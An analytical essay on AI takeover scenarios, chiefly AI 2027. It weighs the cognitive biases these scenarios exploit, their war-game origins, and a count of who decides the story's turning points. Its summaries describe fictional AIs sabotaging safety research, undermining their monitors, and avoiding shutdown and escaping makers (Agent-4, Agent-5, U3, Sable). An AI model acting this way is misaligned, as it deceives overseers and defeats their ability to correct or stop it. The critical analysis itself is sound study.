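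Many people get the direct comparison wrong. In the most famous example, Tversky and Kahneman described Linda, who is 31, outspoken and concerned with social justice. They asked 142 students whether she was more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller active in the feminist movement, and 85 percent chose the second. When other students chose which statement to bet on for a $10 prize, 56 percent still got it wrong. Among 64 graduate students who had taken several statistics courses, 36 percent made the error when rating the two statements on a scale.

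People who knew the subject made this mistake too. Tversky and Kahneman gave 103 practicing physicians descriptions of patients and lists of symptoms to rank by probability. On average, 91 percent of the physicians who could compare the two directly ranked the combination of a likely and an unlikely symptom as more probable than the unlikely symptom alone. They had not misread the question, since 60 of the 62 who were asked said they had understood that a patient could have other symptoms too.

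How common the error is depends on the wording of the question. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer argued that errors of this kind can disappear when researchers ask about frequencies instead of probabilities. Collins, reviewing the 1996 dispute in *Gigerenzer versus Kahneman and Tversky*, sympathises with Gigerenzer's approach but much less with his wish to overturn the earlier findings. Tversky and Kahneman had themselves reported in 1983 that frequency wording made the error less common. They asked students what percentage of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had one. Of 147 students, 65 percent gave the higher figure for the second group. When the question was about how many men out of 100, only about a quarter made the mistake. A later study that Barbara Mellers ran with researchers from both sides found that the error can persist even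 with frequency wording.

*AI 2027*, like other scenarios, takes readers through a single future in order. It would help them to see that future as one of 100 possible ones, but they have to imagine the other 99 themselves.

### Adding a motive

Giving a character a motive can make an event seem more likely. Tversky and Kahneman told 171 students about John P., a mild-mannered importer with a conviction for smuggling who was under police investigation. About half of them saw "Mr. P. killed one of his employees" in a list of possible findings, and the rest saw the same statement with "to prevent him from talking to the police" added. The longer statement covers fewer possibilities, since he might have killed the employee out of revenge or in self-defense. Yet 50 percent of the students who saw it ranked it as more likely than his being a drug addict, compared with 23 percent of those who saw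 the shorter one.

Tversky and Kahneman found that adding a motive tends to make an act seem more likely when the motive explains the act well, seems fairly likely in itself and would not have occurred to the reader. Motives in takeover scenarios often meet these conditions. For example, the claim that Agent-4 sabotages OpenBrain's research to design a successor loyal to itself cannot be more probable than the claim that it sabotages the research, but many readers will probably find the version with the motive easier to believe.

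Details mislead readers mainly through the connections between them. When Tversky and Kahneman asked whether a randomly chosen man was more likely to have had a heart attack, or to have had one and be over 55, 58 percent of 115 students wrongly chose the second. When they changed the question so that one man had the heart attack and an unrelated man was over 55, errors fell to 29 percent. A scenario full of unconnected facts might therefore be less misleading than a shorter one in which each event explains the next. Aristotle wanted that kind of connection in a good plot, so better plotting may make a forecast harder to judge.

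### Imagining an outcome

Sometimes people rate an event as more likely simply because they have imagined it. John Carroll tested this in a study published in 1978. Before the 1976 American presidential election, he had some people imagine Gerald Ford winning and others imagine Jimmy Carter winning. Each group then rated the victory it had imagined as more likely than the other group did. Carroll found a similar effect when he had students imagine a good or a bad season for a college football team.

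Imagining an event can also make it seem less likely. In 1985 Steven Sherman, Robert Cialdini and colleagues had people imagine catching a disease. People thought they were more likely to catch it when its symptoms were concrete and easy to picture, but less likely when the symptoms were vague and took effort to imagine. In a takeover scenario, a gradual loss of influence is harder to picture than a committee meeting, so a writer who asks readers to imagine the gradual loss could leave them less worried about it than before.

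Philip Tetlock's *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) describes exercises in which he asked specialists to judge how likely various futures were for a country, such as Canada holding together or Quebec leaving, and then had them think through scenarios leading to each. Exactly one of the futures had to come true, so their probabilities should have added up to one. After the exercise, the experts' probabilities added up to more than one.

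Suppose, for example, that an expert gives each of four futures a 25 percent chance. She then thinks through a convincing scenario for the first and raises it to 35 percent. If she does the same for the other three without lowering any of the estimates, they add up to 140 percent. They cannot all be right, even though each adjustment seemed reasonable when she made it.

The effect was stronger among the experts Tetlock calls foxes, who draw on many ideas, than among the hedgehogs, who explain most things with one. The foxes had been the better forecasters in the rest of his research. Their open-mindedness seems to have made each new scenario easier for them to believe, so careful experts should not assume they are immune.

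### Ten steps, and six routes

A scenario can be convincing at every step and still be unlikely as a whole. Suppose it has ten steps, each with an 80 percent chance of happening if the earlier ones have happened. The chance that all ten happen is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11 percent. A reader who checks the story one step at a time will find nothing implausible, and may come away thinking the whole scenario's probability is closer to 80 percent than 11.

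That 11 percent is the chance of the exact path, not of its ending. If six paths lead to the same ending, each has a 5 percent chance, and no two can both happen, then the chance of that ending is 6 × 5, or 30 percent. A critic could correctly say that each path has a 95 percent chance of not happening without showing that the ending is unlikely.

Someone defending a scenario can misuse this argument too. The paths add up to 30 percent only if the other five exist and none overlap; otherwise the total is lower. An author who has written one path with a 5 percent chance has given readers a reason to assign the ending at least 5 percent, but needs a separate argument for anything higher.

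Stories also make some endings easier to believe than others. According to Tversky and Kahneman, people who judge probability by imagining scenarios tend to overrate an outcome that follows from one sequence of likely steps and underrate an equally probable one that could happen in many unlikely ways. For example, if an ending depends on ten steps that each have an 89 percent chance, it has about a 31 percent chance overall. Another ending could have almost the same chance through six separate, unlikely paths, but it would tend to seem less probable because no single path makes as good a story as the ten steps.

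This puts diffuse processes at a disadvantage. Humans could gradually lose control by granting permissions in hospitals, banks or ministries, in a great many possible combinations, each of them unlikely. A reader looking for the most convincing story will tend to choose the one about the committee, even if the unremarkable routes are together more probable. So scenarios could mislead readers about how a takeover would happen even if they gave the right idea of how likely one is.

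### Getting absorbed

The experiments on probability used a sentence or two, while *AI 2027* takes hours to read. In 2000, Melanie Green and Timothy Brock used longer stories to study what they call transportation, the experience of being absorbed in a story. In several experiments, they gave people a story about a psychiatric patient who stabs a girl to death in a shopping mall, and used a questionnaire to measure how absorbed the readers were.

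The more absorbed readers were in a story, the more their beliefs agreed with it, for example about how much freedom of movement psychiatric patients should have. More absorbed readers also marked fewer passages when researchers asked them to mark any that seemed false. Telling readers that the story was fiction did not reliably weaken its influence.

The result is difficult to interpret because absorption is hard to assign to people at random. Readers who already feared psychiatric patients may have found the story more gripping, so their beliefs could explain some of their absorption. Other researchers have since found that stories change beliefs on average, but usually only slightly.

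Kokotajlo's distinction between forecasting and fiction should make a great difference to how much a reader believes, but it may make less difference in practice to an absorbed reader if Green and Brock are right. The murder story in their study influenced readers whether or not they thought it was true.

### The illusion of certainty

Critics of *AI 2027* have made much the same complaint without running experiments. Marcus compares the scenario's readers to people who get the Linda problem wrong, and says that humans love vivid scenarios but are bad at estimating probabilities from them. He argues that the scenario depends on a series of unlikely steps and fails if any of them does not happen.

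That last claim is true of the exact path but too strong overall, because many details could change without affecting the ending. In his jasmi.news interview, Kokotajlo mentions that the scenario has Vice President Vance winning the 2028 election, although the team was not confident that Vance would run. If somebody else wins, the scenario as written is wrong, but the argument about Agent-4 is hardly affected. Marcus himself says that a late step would push the timeline back, but the disaster could still happen, even if it came ten years later.

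Marcus is more convincing about where the doubts appear. An appendix to *AI 2027* forecasts when AI will become superhuman at coding, which the rest of the story depends on. Marcus points out that all three forecasts allow for a date much later than 2027, possibly after 2050, and only one gives even a 50 percent chance by 2027. He complains that the story itself never conveys this uncertainty. Readers of the story alone see the systems arrive month by month and have to look elsewhere to learn how unsure the forecasters were.

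Jasmine Sun, the jasmi.news interviewer, mentions a critic on the forum LessWrong who thinks *AI 2027* created a dangerous illusion of certainty because its model had errors. This complaint differs from Marcus's. Numbers and graphs can also make a forecast look more certain than it is, but the conjunction experiments provide little evidence of this effect because their subjects read words.

When Sun asked Kokotajlo whether the format creates such an illusion, he said he does worry about it. He still finds the scenario instructive, though it is unlikely to happen exactly as written. Writing the scenario *What 2026 Looks Like* year by year in 2021 made him ask what chatbots would say when asked about their feelings, and how companies might train them to answer. He says he would not have thought about this otherwise. He also points out that two people who have each written a dated scenario can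 compare them and find where their expectations first diverge.

These are good reasons to write a scenario, but the benefits go mainly to the writer. The critics are worried about readers, who get the conclusions of the finished story without having had to consider the alternatives.

Kokotajlo and his colleagues offer readers two remedies. They say that their scenario is only one of many possible futures, and they want more people to write others, so that readers can see the many ways events could branch. The experiments give some reason to doubt that a disclaimer is enough. Tversky and Kahneman reworded one of the statements about Linda to say that she was a bank teller "whether or not" she was active in the feminist movement. That makes the logic almost impossible to miss, yet 57 percent of 75 students still rated the feminist bank teller as more likely.

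Writing more scenarios seems more promising, since each new branch would give readers another cause to consider. But judging by Tetlock's experts, people may end up believing too strongly in every branch. If all the branches rose in proportion, readers could scale them back, as in the invented example, where 35 percent out of a total of 140 is 25 percent again. Futures that nobody has written get no such boost, however, and they are likely to include the ones that make poor stories. Kokotajlo has also had trouble getting other people to write more branches. He told jasmi.news that a contest for scenarios drew about 15 entries, mostly of very low quality.

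Kokotajlo also says that most people do not mistake the scenario for a confident prediction. He may be right, but neither he nor his critics offer any measurements. A simple test would be to ask some readers to estimate the chance of an AI takeover after reading *AI 2027*, and others after reading a plain summary of its arguments. Even a large difference between the groups would not show whose estimates were more accurate.

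### Authors as their own first readers

The people who write a scenario spend far longer imagining it than anyone else does. *AI 2027* took five people more than half a year of full-time work, according to Kokotajlo. Carroll's and Tetlock's results suggest that this could have raised the writers' own estimate of how likely their scenario was. That could have happened even if they were sincere and had no wish to entertain, since the forecasters in Istanbul were presumably sincere too.

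These experiments all measured how people respond to material that someone else designed, or to a future that someone else asked them to imagine. None of them tested whether forecasters who have to write a plot change the forecast to make a better story, for example by moving a date, inventing a motive or giving a committee a decision that the forecast did not contain. Testing this would require the same people's forecasts from before and after they turned them into a story.

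## How AI 2027 was written

*AI 2027* turned a forecast into a story, and its team has described much of the process. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in mid-2024 and founded the AI Futures Project. For the first couple of months, he worked on the scenario only with Eli Lifland, a top-ranked forecaster. Thomas Larsen, Jonas Vollmer and Romeo Dean joined later, and Scott Alexander came last. Decision-makers could have become more important in the story at several stages, some long before Alexander began rewriting the text.

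### One period at a time

The authors first wrote what they expected to happen up to the middle of 2025, then the next period, and so on until they reached an ending. According to *AI 2027*, they then scrapped the result and did it again.

An author who has already chosen an ending needs something to bring it about, and a meeting where people make a decision is easy to invent. Writing forwards, by asking only what happens next, reduces that need. It probably helped less the second time, when the authors had already reached one ending and knew roughly what had led to it.

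The length of the periods may matter more. The scenario's entries for 2025 and 2026 each cover several months, but most entries for 2027 cover one. If hospitals hand another 6 percent of their staffing decisions to software every year, the change comes to 2 percent over four months, which an author might mention, but only half a percent over one month, which an author would probably leave out. A president can sign an order in an afternoon, so his decisions fit into a period of any length. Kokotajlo's team had a good reason to use shorter periods for 2027, because they expected AI research to speed up enormously that year, but the same short entries also had to cover slower changes in hospitals and among voters.

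*AI 2027* says that its forecast for 2025 and 2026 relies heavily on extending existing trends in computing power, algorithms and test scores. It says those trends become a much poorer guide once AI starts to speed up AI research, and that progress in 2027 could plausibly be up to about five times faster or slower than the scenario describes. For this period, the team drew on war games in which people played presidents and company heads. Kokotajlo told jasmi.news that when they reached "the really crazy parts in 2027" they would pause, run several games and use them as inspiration for what to write next.

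Some of the scenario's leaders may not have come from the war games. In the entry for mid-2026, the Chinese leader commits to a national AI effort that he had previously tried to avoid. Kokotajlo had also thought about companies' strategies before this project. While writing an unpublished scenario at OpenAI, he realized that companies a couple of months behind the leader would have a new interest in demanding regulation. He was already thinking about the future as a contest between a few players, which may be one reason war games appealed to him.

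### Who gets a seat

A tabletop exercise starts with a situation, a set of roles and a facilitator. The players talk and bargain in character, then say what their characters do. The facilitator decides what happens next, sometimes with dice, and describes the new situation for the next round.

*A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk* is AI researcher Steven Adler's account of a game run by the AI 2027 team. About a dozen people took part. One played the US president, another his chief of staff, and one man played the whole AI safety field. Adler played the AI. Each round lasted 30 minutes and represented a few months, during which AI improved at the pace forecast in AI 2027. Adler rolled dice to determine his character's values, and the result was an AI that was not evil but would put its own survival ahead of humanity's interests.

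*Help the AI 2027 team make an online AGI wargame*, the team's advertisement for a software developer, gives the US president, China and the head of a leading AI company as examples of roles. An office-holder represents America, while a single player represents the whole Chinese state. In Adler's game, one man played the entire safety field, whose members have many different employers and opinions. The choice of roles therefore turns some large groups into single characters before the game begins.

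The organizers picked each of these characters for having some influence over AI, which is sensible because players need something to do. But this choice makes players unlikely to discover that many people without much influence could matter together.

In a hypothetical round, the facilitator announces that AI has put two million office workers out of a job. The president offers them a year's pay, the company head promises free retraining, and the facilitator rules that the protests die down. The two players each make a choice, but the facilitator decides both what happens to the workers and how they respond. If the facilitator had ruled that the protests grew, the workers would have mattered more, but mainly by giving the president another decision to make.

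Adler's game and the advertisement both came after AI 2027, so the team may have used different roles in the about 25 exercises that informed the scenario. But a game without a president or a company head would have done little to help continue a story about OpenBrain and the White House.

### Intelligence Rising

A similar game, Intelligence Rising, is better documented. In *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics*, Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024) review 43 games that three of them ran between September 2020 and July 2024. The players form four teams, two for states and two for technology companies, such as the United States, China, Alphabet and Tencent.

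1. Each team chooses up to two policy actions, which can be almost anything, and divides its research effort among AI projects. It can keep either choice secret.
2. All the teams commit to their choices before they learn what the others are doing.
3. The facilitator works out the results together, taking account of each team's budget and its military, cyber and "soft" power.
4. The facilitator tells the players what has happened in the world.

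The American public has no turn in the game. A dice roll determines how it votes, and the facilitator adjusts the roll for factors such as the state of the economy or unrest over unemployment. Mass job losses can therefore help remove a president, but no player decides how the unemployed respond. AI became the deciding issue in a presidential election in only a small number of games, and then only near the end.

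The companies face a much clearer choice. When a team is about to release the most advanced kind of AI in the game, the facilitator nearly always asks whether it wants to delay. No team has delayed because of imminent safety concerns, even though many players came from backgrounds where people worry about AI safety. This is discouraging if the players behave as real companies would.

It also resembles the choice before the Oversight Committee in *AI 2027*, and here the choice arises because the umpire asks whether to release the system. A real company might never face that question directly. It could let a few customers use the system, then a few more, and later connect it to its own research.

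The game is partly meant to create such moments. Intelligence Rising is mainly a teaching exercise, and its briefing slides, *A Strategic Exploration of AI Futures*, promise players experience of the "decision junctures" in AI development. RAND, an American policy research organization, runs exercises that consist entirely of such a moment. Everyone plays a senior national security official on a committee that discusses a crisis and recommends a response to the president. This could teach officials a good deal about how a committee might handle a crisis, but it can't show whether the committee would be important, because every player is on the committee and the game always ends with its recommendation.

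The designers of Intelligence Rising tried other roles in early games, before they had written firm rules. They added teams that could neither develop advanced AI nor directly govern it. These teams had very few actions and tended not to change the outcome much. Gruetzemacher and colleagues think the same might be true in reality because power over AI is so concentrated. They may be right, but the result partly follows from the game, since a team that can neither develop nor regulate AI will struggle to affect the outcome if those are the moves that count.

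The facilitators, who helped design the game, also say that they push its stories in particular directions "both explicitly and implicitly". They recommend a game with many more actors, if someone has the resources to run one. They also regret that start-ups entered the game only as sudden shocks, since small companies went on to produce some of the best AI systems. The choice of seats in 2020 was sensible, but it left out OpenAI, which released ChatGPT two years later. OpenAI was represented through Microsoft, which got a seat mainly because it had invested a billion dollars in OpenAI.

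### More seats, same clock

Sentient Futures, a group concerned with the welfare of animals and other sentient beings, adapted the AI 2027 exercise to include more kinds of roles. Its *AGI Animals Wargame* describes a September 2025 session in Warsaw in which 19 leaders of the animal movement played campaigners, charitable funders, the media and food companies, as well as governments and AI companies. The campaigners should have done well if having a role were enough to make someone important.

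They did badly. In the first round the United States banned cultivated meat (meat grown from animal cells) by executive order, which froze the industry there. Campaigners organized large protests in Africa against a Chinese system for raising chickens, but price and availability mattered far more to consumers. Vegan employees at an AI company went on strike over its work for animal agriculture. They won briefly, until the company had AI that could replace them. The United States and China ended up close to war, as they had in an earlier version of the game.

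Governments may be more powerful than campaigners, but Sentient Futures also reports that public pressure had no time to build up in the game, which lasted only four rounds and three hours. A campaign that slowly changes people's minds needs many moves, while an executive order takes one, so adding a seat for campaigners does little for them unless the game also covers enough time. The monthly entries in AI 2027 put slow change at the same disadvantage.

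A fast timeline can also make a game easier to run. The designers of Intelligence Rising made AI advance faster than in their own median forecasts, mainly to make players consider that progress might be faster than they expected. Gruetzemacher and colleagues also mention a practical reason, that the political world stays familiar if little time passes. In a slower game, the facilitator would have to invent new leaders and perhaps new alliances. I have found no sign that Kokotajlo's team chose its dates for this reason.

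### Lie detectors, and a workshop without roles

Kokotajlo's favourite example of what the team learned from the games is the lie detector. In one game, the players asked their superhuman AIs to invent a reliable one. The team had not considered this, but decided that such AIs could probably do it. The players then used it to enforce a treaty between the United States and China. Every day, each side would ask the other's leaders whether they knew of anyone breaking the agreement. The American president also tested the people around him for loyalty. Many failed, and a coup and a countercoup followed.

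Kokotajlo told jasmi.news that a reliable lie detector could transform the world very quickly, for good or ill. In his account, it affects only leaders and the people around them. No one in the tabletop exercise played a role such as a suspect or a spouse, but the lie detector would also change police interviews, job applications and marriages, and those changes might matter more in the end.

The team considered turning the events of a game directly into the scenario, but decided to write the scenario from scratch and borrow ideas from games. This kept out the effects of unlucky dice rolls and the facilitator's hasty rulings. The authors may still have carried over the habit of asking what the president does next, which they had practised in about 25 exercises.

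AI Impacts, a small think tank that studies the future of AI, held an online workshop where some people wrote dated timelines and others described a day in one character's life. Participants had no assigned roles, and there was no umpire. Kokotajlo says his memory of it is "pretty rusty", but he recalls the organizers starting a timer and everyone beginning to write.

The results suggest that asking for a story about the future is not enough to produce a president with a fateful choice. Kokotajlo gives the example of a woman in 2035 talking to her AI husband. She is a protagonist, but she doesn't have to decide anything that matters to the world, and her day can show how years of diffuse change have affected ordinary life. A timeline doesn't need a protagonist or a turning point.

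Kokotajlo expanded his own workshop piece into *What 2026 Looks Like*, the scenario that made him think about chatbots and their feelings. In it, users tire of the dull answers that companies train chatbots to give, and demand more personality. The result comes from companies and customers responding to each other, without anyone deciding on it. In the game, by contrast, lie detectors led to a treaty and a coup. Two examples are weak evidence, especially as the earlier scenario covered calmer years, but they fit the idea that the games drew the authors' attention towards leaders.

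### A hundred reviewers

The team wrote the draft that became *AI 2027* in December 2024 and sent it out for comment at the end of the month. More than 100 people responded. *AI 2027* says that dozens of experts in AI governance and dozens in technical AI work gave feedback across all the rounds. Kokotajlo adds that they included congressional staff and people from Washington think tanks.

Such reviewers are well placed to notice an implausible White House meeting or AI company. Someone who studies how hospitals adopt software might have pointed out different gaps. So the comments probably improved the scenes with officials and engineers most, although a reviewer who knows government well might also have told the authors that a committee matters less than they thought.

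In the jasmi.news interview, Sun pointed out that the team had published detailed forecasts of computing power and the speed of AI progress but much less on politics. Kokotajlo replied that the team had asked its Washington contacts about the 2028 election and nobody knew. The story depends on the October committee meeting, a political event that the team had less research to support.

Political events changed between drafts. Kokotajlo thinks an earlier version had SB 1047, a Californian AI safety bill, becoming law. The bill failed in reality, and the published scenario has no meaningful regulation. This supports his claim that the team was trying to be accurate, since they dropped an event when the news contradicted it.

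### What Alexander changed

Kokotajlo maintains that Alexander's rewriting did not change what happens in the scenario. *AI 2027* jokes that "the fun parts of the story are his and the boring parts are ours." But in *Introducing AI 2027*, his announcement of the scenario, Alexander takes no credit for the forecast or even for most of the writing.

They agree that other people did the forecasting, and those people would surely have noticed if Alexander had added a coup. But the claim is hard to check because Alexander did his rewriting in early 2025, while the team was incorporating comments from more than 100 people, so style and content were changing together. He had also been volunteering part-time since October 2024, before the December draft existed, so he may have influenced even a committee scene in that draft.

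A rewrite can also change what readers conclude without changing any event. Suppose a draft said that OpenBrain and the government spent October considering the evidence against Agent-4 and kept using it. A rewriter could turn this into a meeting with arguments on both sides and a vote. Readers of the draft might assume that officials would have kept Agent-4 under almost any procedure, while readers of the scene would see that the vote could easily have gone the other way. Even if Kokotajlo is right that the events stayed the same, the rewriting could have made the meeting seem more decisive.

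The December draft would help settle this by showing whether the leak and the finely balanced committee decision were there before the 2025 rewrite. The version the authors scrapped would be better evidence if they wrote it before Alexander joined. It is unclear whether the AI Futures Project has released either, but more than 100 people could comment on the December draft, and any who kept a copy could compare it with the published scenario.

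## Who acts and where the story turns in published scenarios

Readers can check who makes the decisions in the published scenarios, and how much depends on them, without seeing the earlier drafts. Doing so also tests the complaint that takeover stories rely on heroes and villains. This section compares five storylines: the race and slowdown endings of *AI 2027*, Clymer's story of U3, the story of Sable, and *AI 2040*.

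### Counting turning points

Authors seldom say what would have happened if an event had gone the other way, so an event counts as a turning point here if it meets three conditions.

1. The text shows that something else could have happened, for example because a character argues for it or a note mentions it.
2. A later step towards the ending depends on the event.
3. The event comes before any point at which the text treats the outcome as settled.

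The actor is whoever settles the matter, which excludes people who only give advice or suffer the consequences. A president counts as an office-holder, while a government acting collectively counts as a state. An "order" is a decision by someone with the authority to enforce it. A "meeting" is a discussion or negotiation that settles the matter, even by ending without agreement.

The count is original to this reference. Someone else applying the same rule could split one event into two or leave one out, so the broad pattern matters more than the exact totals. For example, one reader in 2026 placed the turning point of AI 2027 at the leak rather than the vote.

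| Part of AI 2027 | Date | Turning point | Actor type | Form |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the split | Mid-2026 | China's General Secretary commits to a national AI effort | Office-holder | Order |
| Before the split | February 2027 | The President decides against nationalizing OpenBrain | Office-holder | Meeting |
| Before the split | February 2027 | China steals Agent-2 | State | Theft |
| Before the split | September 2027 | Agent-3 finds signs of sabotage by Agent-4 | AI system | Discovery |
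| Before the split | October 2027 | A whistleblower leaks the memo | Unnamed person | Leak |
| Before the split | October 2027 | The White House sets up the Oversight Committee | State | Order |
| Both endings | October 2027 | The committee votes on Agent-4 | Committee | Vote (branch point) |
| Race | November 2027 | OpenBrain puts Agent-5 to work and gives it more autonomy | Company | Meeting |
| Race | November 2027 | The President turns down a pause with China | Office-holder | Meeting |
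| Race | December 2027 | Officials come to depend on Agent-5 | AI system | Gradual drift |
| Slowdown | October 2027 | OpenBrain shuts down Agent-4 | Company | Order |
| Slowdown | November 2027 | The President moves rivals' computing power to OpenBrain | Office-holder | Order |
| Slowdown | November 2027 | The committee sets rules for controlling the AIs | Committee | Meeting |
| Slowdown | December 2027 | The United States and China fail to agree on a slowdown | State | Meeting |
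| Slowdown | January 2028 | Chinese leaders order a quick fix for their AI's misalignment | State | Order |
| Slowdown | February 2028 | The President chooses to outrace China | Office-holder | Order |
| Slowdown | April 2028 | OpenBrain keeps going despite pleas for more time | Company | Order |
| Slowdown | July 2028 | The American and Chinese AIs strike a bargain | AI system | Meeting |

Office-holders decide five of the 18 turning points, states decide four, companies and AI systems decide three each, committees decide two, and the whistleblower decides one. No population or market decides any. Thirteen of the 18 turning points are orders or meetings.

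The rule leaves out the November 2028 presidential election in the slowdown ending because nothing later in the ending depends on who won. The vote could have mattered a great deal, since the losing candidate wanted Congress to control the AIs.

### How the story reaches the vote

In *AI 2027*, China's General Secretary distrusts software companies and has long wanted his country to focus on making physical things. Hawks in his party warn him that he can no longer ignore the AI race, so he brings China's AI research under state control. Almost half of the country's AI computing power goes to a group of companies led by DeepCent.

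In February 2027, OpenBrain shows Agent-2 to the American government. A staffer writes a memo with the President's options, which run from business as usual to full nationalization. The President defers to advisers from the tech industry, who think nationalization would ruin a valuable company, and only adds security requirements to OpenBrain's defense contract. The requirements come too late to stop Chinese spies from stealing Agent-2. The President retaliates with cyberattacks on DeepCent, but they do no serious immediate damage. Many of the story's turning points are decisions by leaders, but the leaders don't always get what they want.

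Because of these events, DeepCent is close enough behind in October for opponents of a pause to use its progress as an argument. If the General Secretary had stuck to manufacturing, or the theft had failed, DeepCent would probably have been much further behind. The safety researchers would then have had a stronger case, and the committee would have had an easier choice.

The memo and its leak also depend on someone catching Agent-4. Agent-3 notices that copies of Agent-4 do better at some safety research when random noise is added, as if the noise were disrupting deliberate sabotage. In a note, Kokotajlo and colleagues say they find it very plausible that nobody would have caught Agent-4. In that case there would have been no memo, leak or vote, and OpenBrain would presumably have kept using Agent-4 much as it does in the race ending.

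In "AI 2027", only the slowdown ending requires the committee's vote. A reader who skips the notes could easily conclude that humanity dies because the committee chose badly, but according to those notes, humanity might well have died without the committee learning that it had a choice.

### Two votes of six to four

The race ending of *AI 2027* begins with the committee voting 6–4 to keep using Agent-4, and the slowdown ending begins with it voting 6–4 to slow down and reassess. Only two of the ten members have to change sides to reverse the result, and the text does not report how any member voted.

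The 6–4 margin makes both endings look possible, whereas a 9–1 vote would have made one look far-fetched. It is less clear why the two members change their minds. In the slowdown ending, immense public pressure and the members' own fears of misalignment drive the vote. But the two endings share everything up to the vote, so the members in the race ending have seen the same headlines and heard the same arguments. This shared history isolates the effect of the vote but doesn't show how to win one.

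The two options also differ less than their endings do. The safety researchers asked the committee to stop all internal use of Agent-4, but the committee does not do this immediately even when it votes to slow down. OpenBrain first locks the shared memory through which copies of Agent-4 communicate and brings in several dozen outside researchers. It shuts Agent-4 down only when isolated copies start telling contradictory lies. In the race ending, OpenBrain makes some quick fixes, the warning signs disappear, and its leaders convince themselves that they have dealt with the risk.

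In the slowdown ending, eight more turning points follow the vote. The President uses emergency economic powers to move most of the rival companies' computing power to OpenBrain, which raises its share of the world's total from 20 to 50 percent. A few of those now in charge fantasize about secretly making the AIs loyal to them personally, but none acts, partly because they fear betrayal by their allies or the AIs. The committee then requires its full approval for any change to the AIs' governing principles.

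Some of the later decisions are reckless. In February 2028, OpenBrain's system Safer-3 presents the President with three strategies, including a compromise with China. He chooses the one called "We win, they lose." Two months later, OpenBrain has a superintelligence, Safer-4, and some of the safety team beg for more time to check it. The company continues, although if Safer-4 is misaligned, the humans will find out too late. The humans survive because the new training method works. The October vote gave them time to develop it, but the committee could have voted the same way and the method could still have failed.

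In the race ending, the President gets another chance to stop in November. China is three months behind, and its safety experts have frightened the General Secretary with their case that the AIs are misaligned. He offers unprecedented concessions in return for a pause, and most Americans want their government to negotiate. OpenBrain's leaders ask the President, "Why stop when we are winning?" and he nods.

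In the scenario's timeline, humans still have some chance of control for another month, so the nod may matter as much as the vote. Yet the nod takes up only a few lines and has no alternative ending. Kokotajlo and colleagues could have branched there instead, with a President who agrees to talks. A hopeful version would have been harder to write, since Agent-5 is already inside OpenBrain and sabotaging the system that monitors it.

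### Change that nobody votes on

Much else in *AI 2027* changes without anyone deciding on it. One such diffuse process, as clear as any in the scenario, appears only in a two-sentence note. In mid-2025, people use AI assistants to order food, and most want to approve each purchase. Over the next few years, as the assistants become more reliable, people get used to letting them make small purchases automatically.

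Job losses and public opinion get more space, often as statistics. By July 2027, companies have almost stopped hiring new programmers, and 60 percent of Americans disapprove of OpenBrain while 25 percent approve. By October, AI does a quarter of the remote jobs that existed in 2024. But unemployment has risen by only 1 percent over the year because AI has also created some jobs.

The public matters mainly when someone in power responds to it. The White House considers replacing OpenBrain's chief executive, but intense protests by employees make it back down. Public pressure also helps bring about the slowdown vote. But in November of the race ending, the President can ignore the majority that wants talks with China.

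Kokotajlo and colleagues give a reason for concentrating on so few people. In their scenario, OpenBrain regards the executive branch as basically the only actor that can stop it. Congress and the courts, according to a note, are too slow, too divided or deferential to the President, and too poorly informed. When OpenBrain finishes Agent-2, only 200 people at the company, 50 officials and some Chinese spies know its full abilities. These assumptions leave few other people to make the story's decisions. The small cast is therefore more than a convenience, though the published reason doesn't prove that the assumptions came before the cast.

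In the race ending, the most important change that happens without a vote comes in December 2027. Cabinet officials, military leaders and powerful members of Congress use Agent-5 every day. Within a few months, losing it would feel like losing a laptop and a best friend at once. Some refuse to use it, but rivals who do outcompete them. The narrator calls December "probably the last month in which humans had any plausible chance" of controlling their future.

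This chance ends in December without a signed order, a second vote or any other decision. People are very optimistic over the holidays, and every phone has new apps. Humans could probably still switch Agent-5 off if they tried, but they want to less and less. This is the only one of the 18 turning points that happens gradually, and according to the scenario it is the last one that matters for human control.

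Even this drift is partly directed, because Agent-5 wants the result. It adjusts its advice to suit its aims and brokers favors between politicians. It could probably attempt a coup but prefers to entrench itself slowly, since a coup might lead humans to shut it down. Abbott argued that storytellers add controllers to processes that have none, but AI 2027 includes this controller as part of its forecast of how a misaligned AI would behave.

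Officials who fear losing to better-advised rivals would have reason to rely on Agent-5 even if it had no plan of its own. The scenario does not separate the effects of this fear from those of Agent-5's plan, so a reader cannot tell how much control humans would have lost to an AI without a plan.

### Offices without names

None of the 18 turning points in *AI 2027* depends on a named person. The scenario has a President, a Vice President, a General Secretary and a chief executive, but identifies them only by title. Real people appear as comparisons or in notes. The only one to whom something new happens in the main text is the investor Peter Thiel, who gets a flying car in 2029 in the slowdown ending.

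The same reader who stressed the leak also compared AI 2027 with Stapledon's histories of the future, because it has few characters and a broad scope. The comparison is fair, though Stapledon's species live for millions of years, far longer than the autumn crisis the President faces in AI 2027. The scenario gives the whistleblower, who would be the hero of many thrillers, only one sentence and no motive.

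The best-known takeover scenario does not rely on named characters, but readers can easily guess who holds some of the titles. It begins in 2025 and has a Vice President running in 2028, which suggests JD Vance. Kokotajlo named Vance when he discussed that part of the story.

The scenario also describes the office-holders' feelings, but it represents the public mostly through approval ratings. The President is used to flatterers who later betray him, and he worries that the AIs might be doing the same. The chief executive pretends to be neutral before the committee, then proposes a compromise that lets his company continue at almost full speed. These details make the leaders easier to follow than the millions of people who distrust OpenBrain, even though neither the leaders nor the public are named.

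The named characters are companies and AI systems. Agent-4 has the most developed mind in the story and examines its own motives more closely than any human character does. Kokotajlo and colleagues write, "at the risk of anthropomorphizing," that it likes succeeding at tasks and treats everything else as an annoying constraint. When it designs its successor, it has to work out which of its many drives are its real goals and which are only habits or means to an end.

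### When the protagonist is an AI

The table below compares the main turning points in the other three works. The total of 18 excludes these rows because they are based on summaries and on comments by the works' authors.

| Story | Turning point | Actor type | Form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clymer's U3 | The company presses on despite doubts about U3 | Company | Gradual drift |
| Clymer's U3 | U3 secretly gains control of the company's infrastructure | AI system | Covert takeover |
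| Sable | Galvanic keeps going despite warning signs | Company | Carrying on |
| Sable | Sable escapes its makers | AI system | Escape |
| AI 2040 | The United States and China agree to slow down | Office-holder or states | Agreement (branch point) |
| AI 2040 | They pause at AIs as capable as top human experts | States | Agreement |
| AI 2040 | They hand certain powers to the AIs | States | Agreement |

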